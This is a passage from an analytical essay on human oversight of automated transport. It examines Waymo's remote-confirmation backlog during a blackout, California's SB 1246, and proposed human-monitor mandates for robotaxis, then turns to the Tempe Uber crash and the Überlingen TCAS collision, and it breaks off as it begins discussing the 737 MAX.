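Waymo chose these checks itself. California's rules at the time required a communication link between a driverless car and a remote operator, but they did not require the car to wait for the operator to approve a crossing. So the blackout is evidence about the effects of human confirmation, and only indirectly about laws that require it. A law requiring the same check would probably have produced the same queue, and the problem would have been harder to fix. Waymo announced changes within three days, but under a mandate it would have had to persuade a regulator first.

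That freedom can harm the public if a company drops a check that was preventing crashes. Neither Waymo's filing nor its blog post gives the number of requests in which the remote worker told the car not to go. The check added little safety if that happened once in 10,000 requests, but if it happened once in 100, letting cars cross without the check could be dangerous, even if driverless cars crash less often than human drivers overall.

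The human confirmation check protected passengers and other road users from a car that misjudged a junction, but part of the new risk fell on a patient waiting for an ambulance. In Graham and Wiener's typology, this is a risk transformation, in which other people bear a different kind of harm. A designer who looked only at collisions would have missed the risk to the patient, because a stationary car rarely seems dangerous to the people inside it. Smith has argued for years that engineering standards should set a minimum for what counts as a safe fallback. In his view, a car that pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not arguably doesn't qualify for the level of automation at which a car operates without human help.

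The harm caused by the queue is harder to estimate. The Commission's figure of 1,593 stops counts any stop of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside assistance, so it includes more than cars waiting at dark signals. Waymo objects that it often can't tell whether the assistance was necessary without an expert reviewing each stop, and that some cars had stopped because of congestion or erratic drivers. Comparing the stops with the 7,000 successful crossings would not give a valid failure rate, because a car that waited a long time and then crossed may appear in both figures.

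Waymo's 96% figure is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a car that blocked a junction for twenty minutes and then drove away counts as resolved without retrieval. The relevant measure is how long the cars blocked the road, which Waymo declined to disclose at the March hearing.

The city's evidence also has gaps. SFMTA found 42 separate reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved Waymo cars blocking public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. These counts are probably too low, because staff busy with the emergency kept poorer records. But calls to 911 were about 40% above average that day, and the large majority were unrelated to driverless cars. The city admits it is difficult to separate the effects of the outage from those of the stranded cars.

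The car at the substation was in the way more than two hours before the surge in requests, so the evening's backlog cannot have caused that obstruction. The cars that blocked the ambulance and the fire unit did so during the surge, and a link is plausible, but the city's records do not show why either car had stopped. The hotline had also failed before the blackout. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text message from the mayor. Better confirmation checks alone would probably not have fixed the hotline problem.

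### Fewer requests or more people

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of confirmation requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out for its cars, so they need confirmation at dark signals less often. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also triggers an internal alert, so managers can act earlier. In the invented example, cutting requests by a fifth would stop the queue from growing. Hiring enough people to answer 25% more requests would do the same, but the company would have to keep hiring as the fleet grew.

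Letting cars cross with less human confirmation may increase the target risk. During the blackout, police directed traffic by hand at some junctions, where a car that treated the dark signal as an ordinary four-way stop could drive against an officer's instructions. The remedy is also designed for this blackout, while SFMTA is worried about earthquakes, which could cause gas leaks and fires and damage evacuation routes all at once. If the mobile network failed too, cars might be unable to reach remote workers, however many were on duty.

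An early version of California's Senate Bill 1246, by State Senator Dave Cortese, required at least one remote worker for every three cars. Reason Foundation objected to this requirement in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*. By May 2026, the bill required one for every five. According to the Assembly Committee on Transportation's analysis, *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The bill would have required 600 with the whole fleet on the road.

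The committee's analysis cites a study by Bogg and Birrell, which found that people supervised best when watching five cars and could cope with up to nine for a short time. With only three cars, they tended to mistake normal driving for a problem and take over unnecessarily. The original ratio might therefore have increased wrongful overrides. However, the study was about people who monitor cars continuously, while Waymo's assistants respond to requests, so five may not be the right number for them either.

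The Reason Foundation, which opposed the bill, rightly objected that a ratio ignores how often cars need help. A fleet whose cars each send one request a day needs far fewer people than a fleet whose cars each send one every hour. The ratio's main advantage is that an inspector can check it without access to the company's confidential data. The committee recommended removing the ratio, partly because the cars would improve while the law stayed the same, and legislators removed it.

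The governor signed the final law on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2028. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), requires companies to have enough remote staff to respond immediately whenever a car or caller requests support, unless a wider telecommunications failure interferes. This is better than a staffing ratio because it regulates response time rather than headcount. But the law does not define "immediately", and a company could comply for years without having enough staff to handle a blackout.

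Companies must also have enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions identified in their own hazard analysis and planning. A company that assumes its requests are independent will underestimate that number, and this clause does not require it to plan for an event that affects the whole fleet.

The law is stricter about on-site help. Companies previously had no duty to send anyone when their cars caused an obstruction (Conklin, 2026, *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*). From 2028 they must immediately dispatch a local technician who can move or tow the car. This would have helped with the about 63 cars that needed retrieval during the blackout, but much less with the other 1,500 stops, after which the cars drove on by themselves. The law also requires remote drivers to be in the United States, but that would not have shortened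 the queue. The requirement does not cover remote assistants, some of whom Waymo employs in the Philippines.

An earlier draft of the bill could have created another queue by making companies notify emergency officials of any event that might affect multiple cars. The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance warned in *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) that notices about minor incidents could overload officials. The final law requires notice only of failures that affect a substantial number of cars in one area and may create a traffic hazard or impede emergency response.

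An earlier law, in force since 1 July 2026, deals with the hotline more directly by requiring companies to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds. When an official declares an area off limits, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. That order lets a person control the whole fleet's response without approving each car separately, so the person's work does not grow with the number of cars.

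### A penalty for blocking first responders

The 2026 law also lets a court fine a company up to $10,000 for each car that interferes with emergency operations for more than 30 minutes after an official requests a technician. Unlike a staffing ratio, the fine lets the company choose the cheapest way to clear the road, such as better software, more remote staff or a nearby tow truck. It also gives the company a financial reason to avoid delaying ambulances for people who are not its customers.

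But 30 minutes is a long time in an emergency, and the count starts only when someone calls the hotline. Firefighters moved the car at the substation themselves, so that case would probably not have led to a penalty. On Grant Avenue, the city's account ends ten minutes after the dispatcher's call. The ambulance lost 40 minutes, but staff did not call the hotline until 14 minutes after it had set out. They were still asking for a crew 27 minutes after that call, just under the limit.

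Even if all three cases had qualified, the fines would have totaled at most $30,000, probably less than the cost of employing one more remote assistant in the United States for a year. The law also allows a fine of up to $5,000 for each failure to dispatch a technician immediately, which may matter more because it doesn't depend on the half-hour limit. Measuring the half hour from when a car first blocks the road would account for more of the harm, but only if the company can detect the obstruction without waiting for a call.

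## Laws that require a human monitor in driverless cars

During the San Francisco blackout, a person sitting in a stopped Waymo car could have driven it out of the junction without waiting for a remote worker. On 1 October 2026 the Minneapolis City Council voted to require such a person, called a human monitor, in every driverless taxi in the city. The mayor vetoed the ordinance, but politicians in Boston and New Jersey have proposed similar rules. A monitor can prevent some crashes, but paying one makes a driverless taxi more expensive to run. If passengers go back to ordinary drivers as a result, those drivers may have more crashes than the monitors prevent.

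### The Minneapolis ordinance

The ordinance required the monitor to have a driving licence and the company to pay them at least the minimum wage (MPR News, *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday*, 2026). The proposal put a human on the loop by placing the monitor in the driver's seat with "immediate access to controls for steering, braking, and acceleration" (quoted in Rogelberg, *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos*, 2026).

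The sponsors cited both safety and jobs. Council member Robin Wonsley pointed to other cities where Waymo cars had caused traffic jams, obstructed first responders and passed stopped school buses. She also wanted to protect the city's thousands of rideshare drivers, several of whom spoke at a public hearing in September. The rules would not have taken effect until October 2027, which she said left time to adjust them as the council learned more.

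MPR News' *Minneapolis residents weigh in on driverless taxi regulations* (2026) reported that residents at the hearing disagreed about safety. One woman said her Tesla had tried to drive her into a deep ditch near some roadworks, and that she still took over in tricky conditions. Her experience is a good reason to keep a driver in her car, but it is weak evidence about Waymo's cars, which use different software and sensors. Justin Salisbury, a blind resident, said that drivers sometimes cancelled his rides suddenly and that he might choose a driverless car if he could.

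Waymo called the proposal "a de facto ban", and a spokesperson for Mayor Jacob Frey called it "a back door ban". Frey wanted the state to regulate driverless cars instead, and his office warned that the ordinance would invite the state to overrule the city. The council needed nine votes to override his veto, but the vote on 15 October was 7–5, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*. MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026) reports that the sponsors promised to try again. The neighbouring city of St Paul ordered a study of possible rules the same week.

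MPR News' *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions* (2026) explains that a Minnesota task force recommended allowing cars without drivers under new regulations, but legislators have not passed any. Mass Transit's *Bill to smooth arrival of Waymo, other self-driving vehicles* describes two rival state bills. One would stop cities from setting their own limits, while the other would ban driverless cars until an advisory board had studied them and then require a human safety operator in every vehicle.

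### Boston and New Jersey

Boston councillors had proposed a measure like the one in Minneapolis eleven months before Rogelberg reported that no other American city had done so. Their proposal would keep driverless taxis off the road until the city had studied the effect on rideshare drivers' jobs and set up a permit system. Even then, each car would need a human safety operator able to intervene, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boston Weighs Curbs on Driverless Taxis in Threat to Waymo* (2025). A good safety record alone would not end that requirement.

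In New Jersey, a 2025 bill by State Senator Andrew Zwicker would also have set up a three-year pilot programme with a person in the driver's seat throughout. A Waymo representative told legislators that this would delay the company's service until at least 2028, New Jersey 101.5 reported. On 11 May 2026, a Senate committee adopted a new version, the New Jersey Legislature's *An Act establishing a fully autonomous vehicle pilot program* (2026). Zwicker's revised plan requires a human driver only until a company completes the first phase of testing without incident, according to Route Fifty's *Driverless cars get green light from NJ Senate panel* (2026).

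The staged approach is better than a permanent mandate because it lets the requirement end when the evidence improves. But the strength of the evidence from an incident-free phase depends on what counts as an incident and how far the cars drive. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the cities where it operates have about 0.21 serious crashes (those that seriously injure or kill someone) per million miles. If crashes are independent, a car that is only as safe as those drivers has an 81% chance (e^−0.21) of driving a million miles without a serious crash. Driverless cars would have to drive about 14 million miles without one before a regulator could be 95% confident that they were safer than the human drivers.

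A stricter test would count every crash in which anyone is hurt. Human drivers have about 3.77 of those per million miles, so a car no better than they are would have a 2% chance of passing by luck. Waymo's cars still have 0.67 per million miles, including some crashes in which other drivers run into them, so they would fail the same test about half the time. A regulator could avoid this by checking that the crash rate is below a limit instead of requiring zero incidents.

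Testing a car with a monitor inside can also hide the car's failures. If the monitor brakes in time, there is no crash to record, and the car and monitor together may pass a test that the car would have failed alone. The regulator would need to know how often the monitor intervened and what the car would otherwise have done.

The New Jersey bill would also require driverless cars to carry both cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Popa (2026) notes in *New Jersey's robotaxi bill could ban Tesla over lidar* that this would exclude Tesla's robotaxis, which rely on cameras, unless the company changed its hardware. Compliance with such a rule is easy to check, but the rule could exclude safe cars that lack the required sensors and still admit unsafe cars.

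### The monitor in the Tempe crash

A human monitor was behind the wheel of the self-driving car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road at night when a Volvo that Uber had adapted for testing hit her at 39 mph. The NTSB published its findings on the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

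Uber's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It then switched between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded the record of her earlier movement with each change, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised the emergency with 1.2 seconds left, but Uber had programmed the car to hold back hard braking for one second in case the alarm was false. Uber relied on the operator to act during that second. By the end of it, the car could no longer avoid her, and it sounded a warning 0.2 seconds before the impact.

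The operator had been streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked up about a second before the crash and braked after it.

The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking. Uber disabled it whenever Uber's own software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with the braking system switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

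The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash that killed Herzberg or make it less severe, and named the actual operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for doing too little to keep its operators attentive. The company had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one a few months before the crash, and its managers rarely checked the video from inside the cars.

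The Tempe crash is also a clear example of designers making a system less safe because they expected a person to compensate. In the formula for the total effect of review, this is a rise in e′. One crash can't show how often this happens, and Uber chose the design itself rather than following an oversight mandate. After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay, neither of which required a more alert operator.

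Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. This outcome resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, although the operator was partly to blame because she had broken a company rule against using a phone.

### What a monitor can add to a safer car

Staying alert is even harder when the car makes fewer mistakes. Suppose a monitor rides 100 miles a shift for 250 shifts a year. At Waymo's current crash rates, the monitor would be in a crash that hurt someone about once every 60 years, and in one that killed or seriously injured someone about once every 3,600 years. Dangerous moments that don't end in a crash are more frequent, but most monitors would still never prevent a serious injury in their whole careers, and immediate access to the brake doesn't help much if they have stopped watching the road.

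A monitor can also make things worse by grabbing the wheel when the car is handling the situation correctly. Requiring a monitor also means that someone could be hurt in a car that would otherwise be empty on its way to collect a passenger.

Monitors are more useful when a car is stuck. They could move it out of the way of an ambulance or follow a police officer's hand signals, and they would have minutes rather than fractions of a second to act. They would therefore do more to address Wonsley's complaint about first responders than her complaint about school buses, where the monitor would have to notice the mistake before the car drove past. This benefit is largely missing from crash statistics. But putting a monitor in every car is an expensive way to provide it, compared with using technicians who can reach a stranded car quickly.

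### Tesla's monitors in Austin

Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee in each car. The employee usually sat in the front passenger seat and could stop the car but not steer it, a weaker arrangement than Minneapolis wanted. The news site Electrek counted 14 crashes in the city that Tesla had reported to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety agency, by mid-January 2026. Electrek estimated that the cars had driven roughly 800,000 miles, or about 57,000 for each crash.

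These crashes cannot show that monitors don't work, because the reports omit any crashes that a monitor prevented. The monitors could have prevented none, or they could have prevented 50 out of 64 and left these 14. Tesla also withheld its descriptions of what happened, so outsiders could not tell which crashes a more alert monitor might have avoided. Other drivers may have been at fault in some of them.

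Comparing Tesla with Waymo does not solve this problem, because their cars differ in many ways besides whether a monitor is on board. Comparing Tesla's monitored rides with the unmonitored rides it began offering in January 2026 would also be unreliable if the company removed monitors first where driving was easiest.

A fair trial would assign monitors at random to cars with the same software on the same routes. If monitors halved the crash rate to one per 57,000 miles, the trial would need about 1.4 million miles with monitors and as many without them to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Tesla could run this trial, but it would be hard to defend if the company already had reason to think the unmonitored cars were unsafe. No city could run a trial large enough to detect a difference in crashes as rare as Waymo's most serious ones.

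### The displacement sum

Even without knowing how many crashes a monitor prevents, it is possible to work out the most that a monitor could achieve. By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their record with an estimate of how human drivers would have performed over the same distance in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
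| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

For serious crashes, the 95% reduction amounts to 55 fewer. This implies that human drivers would have had about 58 and that Waymo had about three. The sum then has four steps:

1. Assume that a monitor would have prevented all three of Waymo's serious crashes without causing any others.
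2. Assume that the rule moves a share s of Waymo's miles to human drivers of average safety.
3. Those drivers would have 58 × s serious crashes.
4. The rule adds more serious crashes than it prevents if 58 × s is greater than 3, that is, if s is greater than 3/58, or about 5.2%.

If 20% of Waymo's miles shifted to human drivers, they would have about 11.6 serious crashes on those miles, and the rule would add a net 8.6. If Waymo withdrew and human drivers covered all its miles, the rule would add 55.

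The first assumption is very generous to the monitor. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them, and a monitor can do little about a speeding driver who hits the car from behind. If monitors prevented half the serious crashes, the threshold would fall to about 2.7%.

No one has published an estimate of how many miles a monitor rule would shift from driverless cars to human-driven ones. The case against requiring child seats on aircraft had a similar weak point, which was how many families would drive instead of flying. But a parent who has to buy another ticket may still fly, whereas a taxi company that has to pay monitors may cancel its whole driverless service, because their wages remove much of the saving from not employing drivers and the company still has to pay for sensors and software.

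Waymo has an obvious interest in exaggerating this effect, and it gives no measurement when it speaks of a "de facto ban". Still, losing one mile in twenty would be enough to cancel the benefit of a perfect monitor. A permanent mandate would probably cause a larger loss than that. A requirement limited to early testing might not, since companies often test with people behind the wheel anyway. Waymo was doing so in Minneapolis when the council voted, and it had not announced when it would start taking passengers.

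### Disputes over the human benchmark

The comparison comes from Waymo, which sells the rides, and some experts are sceptical of the company's research, according to Mass Transit. Waymo has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals and lets anyone download the data. Rogelberg also mentions a July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, which found that Waymo's cars had a lower crash rate than human-driven cars. Waymo is therefore unlikely to have invented its results, but it is fair to question whether the comparison uses the right human drivers.

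The benchmark includes drunk drivers, teenagers and people in old cars. Passengers who could not take a Waymo would often ride with an Uber or Lyft driver, who may be safer than average. Waymo says no public data allow a proper comparison with rideshare drivers. If rideshare drivers have half as many serious crashes per mile as the benchmark, the threshold doubles to about 10%.

The age of the cars probably matters less. Waymo describes a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models.

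Some of the uncertainty comes from Waymo having had only three serious crashes. The 95% range for the number expected over the same distance is about 0.6 to 8.8, so the threshold could be anywhere from 1% to 15% even if the benchmark is exactly right. Waymo also relies on police reports to identify serious crashes and does not count a crash as serious if it cannot get the report in time. One missed crash would raise the threshold from 5.2% to 6.9%. On the other hand, Waymo does not adjust the human figure for serious crashes that were not reported to the police, which may make human drivers look safer than they are.

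Deaths are rarer still, and Waymo does not report them separately because it has not driven far enough to find a statistically significant difference. The American rate is a little over one death per 100 million miles, which would mean only about three deaths over Waymo's total distance. A driverless car could prevent many serious injuries and still be no better at avoiding deaths, but it is hard to see why that would happen, since driverless cars eliminate drunk driving and Waymo designs its cars to keep to the speed limit.

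The data also don't show how the cars would perform in Minneapolis. They come from Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area, where it hardly ever snows, and they exclude freeways. The benchmark varies between these places, from 0.10 serious crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 0.39 in San Francisco. There is a reasonable case for having monitors during a company's first winter in a snowy city, when nobody knows how often the car will need help.

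### Passengers who would take the bus

Some passengers who lost access to a driverless taxi would take a bus, walk or stay at home. Buses are much safer per passenger than cars, and an extra passenger on an existing service adds almost no traffic. If half of the lost Waymo miles moved to buses or disappeared, and those trips caused no additional crashes, the threshold would again be about 10%.

These adjustments raise the threshold, as the following table shows for a monitor who prevents every serious crash:

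| Assumption | Share of Waymo's miles at which the rule adds serious crashes |
| --- | --- |
| All lost miles go to average human drivers | 5.2% |
| The replacement drivers have half the benchmark crash rate | 10% |
| Half of the lost miles move to buses or disappear | 10% |
| Waymo's true crash rate is at the top of the 95% range | 15% |
| All three adjustments together | 60% |

The 5% figure is therefore fragile, but the objection to a rule that keeps Waymo out altogether is much stronger. Such a rule would add serious crashes even with all three adjustments. With only the adjustment for buses, a complete ban would not break even with a perfect monitor until almost 95% of the lost miles disappeared from human-driven cars.

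The threshold also depends on which injuries are counted. For crashes with any injury, it is about 18%, because Waymo's advantage over human drivers is smaller for these than for serious-injury crashes. With perfect monitors, a rule that moved 10% of miles could therefore reduce injury crashes overall while increasing serious ones. Most people would rightly give more weight to the serious ones.

### Companies without a record

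Waymo's numbers can't be used to judge a company that has just started. If a monitor prevents every crash, the rule does more harm than good only when the share of miles that moves to human drivers exceeds the company's crash rate divided by the human rate. If the company's cars crash half as often as human drivers, that share is half. If they crash equally often, moving passengers to human drivers doesn't reduce safety, and any crash that a monitor prevents is a gain. If they crash more often, even a rule that forces the company out of the city makes the streets safer.

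Requiring a human monitor in every driverless taxi would do the most good at a new company whose cars still make frequent mistakes, and the most harm at a company that has already shown that its cars are safer than the alternative. New Jersey's staged bill accounts for this difference better than the Minneapolis or Boston proposals do. But a regulator should be careful about accepting one company's driving record as evidence that another company's cars are safe, or an old version's record as evidence that new software is safe.

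### Protecting jobs as well as lives

Crash figures alone cannot show that a rule is wrong if its main purpose is to protect jobs. Crootof and colleagues call protecting jobs the "warm body" role, and it is a legitimate aim for a city council. Jamal Osman, a Minneapolis council member, argued that rideshare drivers spend their earnings locally, while money spent on Waymo goes to Silicon Valley.

The ordinance's two aims conflict. It could create jobs for monitors, but only if the driverless service can stay in business despite the extra cost. Or it could protect people who already drive for Uber and Lyft by keeping their passengers from switching to Waymo. In the second case, if Waymo's figures hold in Minneapolis, each mile driven by a rideshare driver instead of Waymo would carry a higher risk of a serious crash. The people hurt would include pedestrians, cyclists and the rideshare drivers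 themselves.

The council could still decide that thousands of livelihoods are worth that risk. Keeping out a fleet that would have driven 10 million miles a year would add about two serious crashes annually, based on Waymo's figures. The council would also have to weigh the loss to residents like Salisbury, who would no longer have a way to get to work that doesn't depend on whether a driver accepts him.

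## Collision warnings in aircraft and the controller's contrary order

Unlike the monitor in a driverless taxi, who has only one machine to watch and no one else giving orders, airline pilots can receive contradictory instructions. When two aircraft are about to collide, an onboard computer tells the crew to climb or descend, while an air traffic controller may be telling them to do the opposite. On 1 July 2002, near Überlingen in southern Germany, one crew obeyed the computer, the other obeyed the controller, and the aircraft collided, killing 71 people. The collision shows how deadly conflicting authority can be, although the computer was not AI but conventional automation that followed fixed rules written by engineers.

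### How the warning system works

The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude. It calculates each aircraft's distance from the time the reply takes, and estimates every second how soon the two aircraft will be closest. Above 20,000 feet, according to BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German accident investigators' account of Überlingen, a recorded voice calls "traffic, traffic" about 48 seconds before the closest point, so that the crew starts looking for the other aircraft. At about 35 seconds, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb".

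If both aircraft carry TCAS, their computers coordinate by radio so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". The pilots should react within five seconds and reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet a minute. Each aircraft then climbs or descends about 700 feet before they pass, so two aircraft that started at the same altitude pass about 1,400 feet apart. If one crew moves opposite to its instruction, most of that gap disappears.

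The controller has no part in this exchange. In 2002 controllers did not automatically receive TCAS advisories, so they depended on a radio call from a crew that was busy avoiding a collision.

### The near miss over Japan

The danger had already become obvious on 31 January 2001, when two Japan Airlines jets with 677 people on board nearly collided near Yaizu. A controller who meant to tell a DC-10 to descend gave the order to a Boeing 747 instead. TCAS told the 747's crew to climb and the DC-10's crew to descend. The 747's captain obeyed the controller and the DC-10's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. The 747's pilots saw the other jet in time to dive beneath it. Nobody died, but the manoeuvre injured 100 people.

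### Fifty seconds over Überlingen

Seventeen months later, a Tupolev passenger jet with 69 people on board was flying from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 cargo jet with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. They were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet, and air traffic control in Zurich was handling both.

One controller was handling all of Zurich's airspace from two workstations. His colleague had gone to rest, and BFU found that managers had tolerated this practice for years. Technicians were changing the radar system, and their work had disabled the on-screen collision warning and the main telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision and tried to phone Zurich eleven times, but they could not get through.

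| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Cargo jet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21:34:42 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 21:34:49 | The controller begins an order to descend quickly to 35,000 feet | |
| 21:34:56 | The order ends and the crew starts down. TCAS: "climb, climb" | TCAS: "descend, descend" |
| 21:34:58 | | The captain switches off the autopilot and starts down |
| 21:34:59 | The copilot points out the call to climb. The captain replies that the controller "is guiding us down" | |
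| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the order | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 21:35:19 | | The crew reports a "TCAS descent" by radio |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS: "increase climb". The copilot speaks up again | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's copilot was right, but he had no official duties on that flight and was sitting behind the pilots. The captain was an instructor and the airline's chief pilot. He had just heard a human controller describe the conflict and give an urgent order to resolve it, and the crew had already begun to comply. The controller then made things worse by saying the other aircraft was ahead to the right, when it was to the left.

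The controller never heard the cargo jet's report. Once he saw the Tupolev descending, he thought he had solved the problem and turned to a delayed Airbus that was calling on another frequency. Even if he had kept watching, his radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds and would not have shown the cargo jet's descent until eight seconds before the collision.

### How two workable instructions caused a collision

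Either instruction could have prevented the accident if both crews had acted on the same one. A simulation by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS accurately. BFU concluded that the controller's order came too late to keep the required separation but would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted, because the Tupolev would have descended while the cargo jet stayed level.

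| | Cargo jet follows TCAS and descends | Cargo jet keeps its assigned altitude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Tupolev follows TCAS and climbs** | Safe | Probably safe |
| **Tupolev follows the controller and descends** | Collision | Safe |

Suppose each crew in this situation independently follows TCAS with probability p, and otherwise does what the controller has told it. The probability of the fatal combination is then p(1 − p), which is zero if everyone follows TCAS or everyone follows the controller, and peaks at 25% when crews are evenly split. If nine crews in ten follow TCAS, the risk is still 9%, the same as if only one in ten does. A rule giving TCAS priority can therefore leave a lot of danger even if most pilots follow it most of the time.

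TCAS could in principle have corrected the error by reversing its advice and instructing the cargo jet to climb. But the software allowed this only if the cargo jet was already more than 100 feet above the other aircraft, a condition meant to prevent frequent reversals. The two jets were descending at almost the same altitude, so the condition was never met. Engineers had already developed a modification that would have triggered a reversal in this case, but neither aircraft had it.

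### What the rules said in 2002

The Tupolev crew's operations manual contained support for either choice. One passage described correctly following controllers' orders, together with looking out of the window, as the most important tool for avoiding collisions. Another prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to a TCAS advisory.

The international rules weren't much better. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, warned against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory, but put the warning in a volume of mainly technical specifications. Its operating procedures said that nothing in them should stop pilots from "exercising their best judgement and full authority". The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which a pilot could take to mean that the controller's instructions took priority.

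The BFU agreed in principle that the pilot should have the final decision, but pointed out that in these seconds the pilot has no better basis for it than TCAS. At night, neither crew could judge the other aircraft's altitude or path by eye. Bainbridge identified this weakness in human monitors, and it is a good argument against leaving the choice to the pilot's judgement.

A rule that always favoured the controller would also have prevented this collision, so preventing it does not by itself explain why TCAS should outrank the controller. The better reason is that TCAS issues an advisory only after the controller's separation has broken down. Giving the controller priority would mean relying on the safeguard that had just failed. Over Japan, the controller's order was a mistake.

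In October 2002, before finishing its investigation, the BFU asked ICAO to require pilots to follow TCAS whatever the controller said. ICAO changed its procedures in November 2003. OPSGROUP, an association of people who work in flight operations, says pilots must now follow the advisory unless a greater danger, such as terrain or a stall, threatens the aircraft.

### How often pilots follow the advisories

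Crews do not always follow the rule, although it is clear. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, used radar data from nine million flight hours over the busiest part of Europe. They could assess 1,032 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. After eight seconds, crews had followed 38% correctly, responded too weakly to 24%, responded too strongly to 5% and moved in the opposite direction in 34%. The international associations of pilots and controllers called the trend alarming in IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*.

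The 34% probably overstates how many pilots disobeyed. About nine in ten of these cases involved an advisory to level off, which TCAS typically issues when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast towards its assigned altitude. A pilot who is slow to stop a climb can look like one who has decided to continue it. Of the 759 level-off advisories, 315 were in the "opposite" group at eight seconds and 132 at 12 seconds. Only 64 advisories ended in between, so at least 119 of the 315 crews had stopped going the wrong way.

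A pilot can also meet ICAO's standard and still miss the eight-second deadline. The standard allows five seconds to react and another 3.1 to bring a level aircraft to the required vertical speed, a total of 8.1 seconds.

Crews' responses to climb and descend advisories, the kind issued at Überlingen, are harder to excuse. After eight seconds, crews had followed only 24% of these advisories correctly and had gone the opposite way in 12%. In most of the rest, they had responded too weakly. Of the 42 climb advisories that lasted at least 16 seconds, crews had followed only six correctly and were going the wrong way in nine. This small group may overstate the problem, because a prompt response tends to resolve the conflict and end the advisory sooner.

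These responses rarely have consequences. In 84% of the encounters only one aircraft received an advisory, and an aircraft already about to level off would often have missed the other anyway. According to FlightGlobal, EUROCONTROL acknowledged that dangerous cases were too rare to support statistically significant conclusions about safety. Still, Michalski and Drozdowski found that aircraft generally passed further apart when crews followed the advisory than when they didn't. A pilot who has ignored several advisories without harm may also come to believe that ignoring them is safe.

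### Autopilots that fly the manoeuvre

According to 50SkyShades' *Risks from in flight pilot error persist*, Airbus equipped its A380 and A350 jets so that the autopilot can carry out the advisory, climbing or descending without any action by the pilot. Airbus did this partly because it worried that pilots would react too slowly or incorrectly. The crew moves from being in the loop to being on the loop, because it no longer has to fly the maneuver but can still disconnect the autopilot and take over.

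The main benefit of automatic flying is probably that the aircraft manoeuvres in the right direction, rather than that it responds sooner. At 1,500 feet a minute, a five-second delay loses about 125 feet of separation, whereas descending instead of climbing can eliminate the separation entirely. But automatic flying helps only if the crew leaves the autopilot on. The Tupolev's crew switched off the autopilot's pitch control to obey the controller, just as TCAS issued its instruction to climb.

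Automation can also create new disagreements. In an experiment reported in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013), pilots complied for 96.6% of an advisory's duration on average, but complied fully in only 68% of runs. Automatic execution increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced the share of time in compliance during crossing climbs, which take the aircraft up through the other's altitude. Perhaps pilots intervened because the autopilot seemed to be steering them towards the danger. Training was also effective and doesn't require a new autopilot.

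### The Boeing 737 MAX

Überlingen does not show that pilots should generally give way to software. The Boeing 737 MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those of earlier 737s, which changed how it handled close to a stall. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

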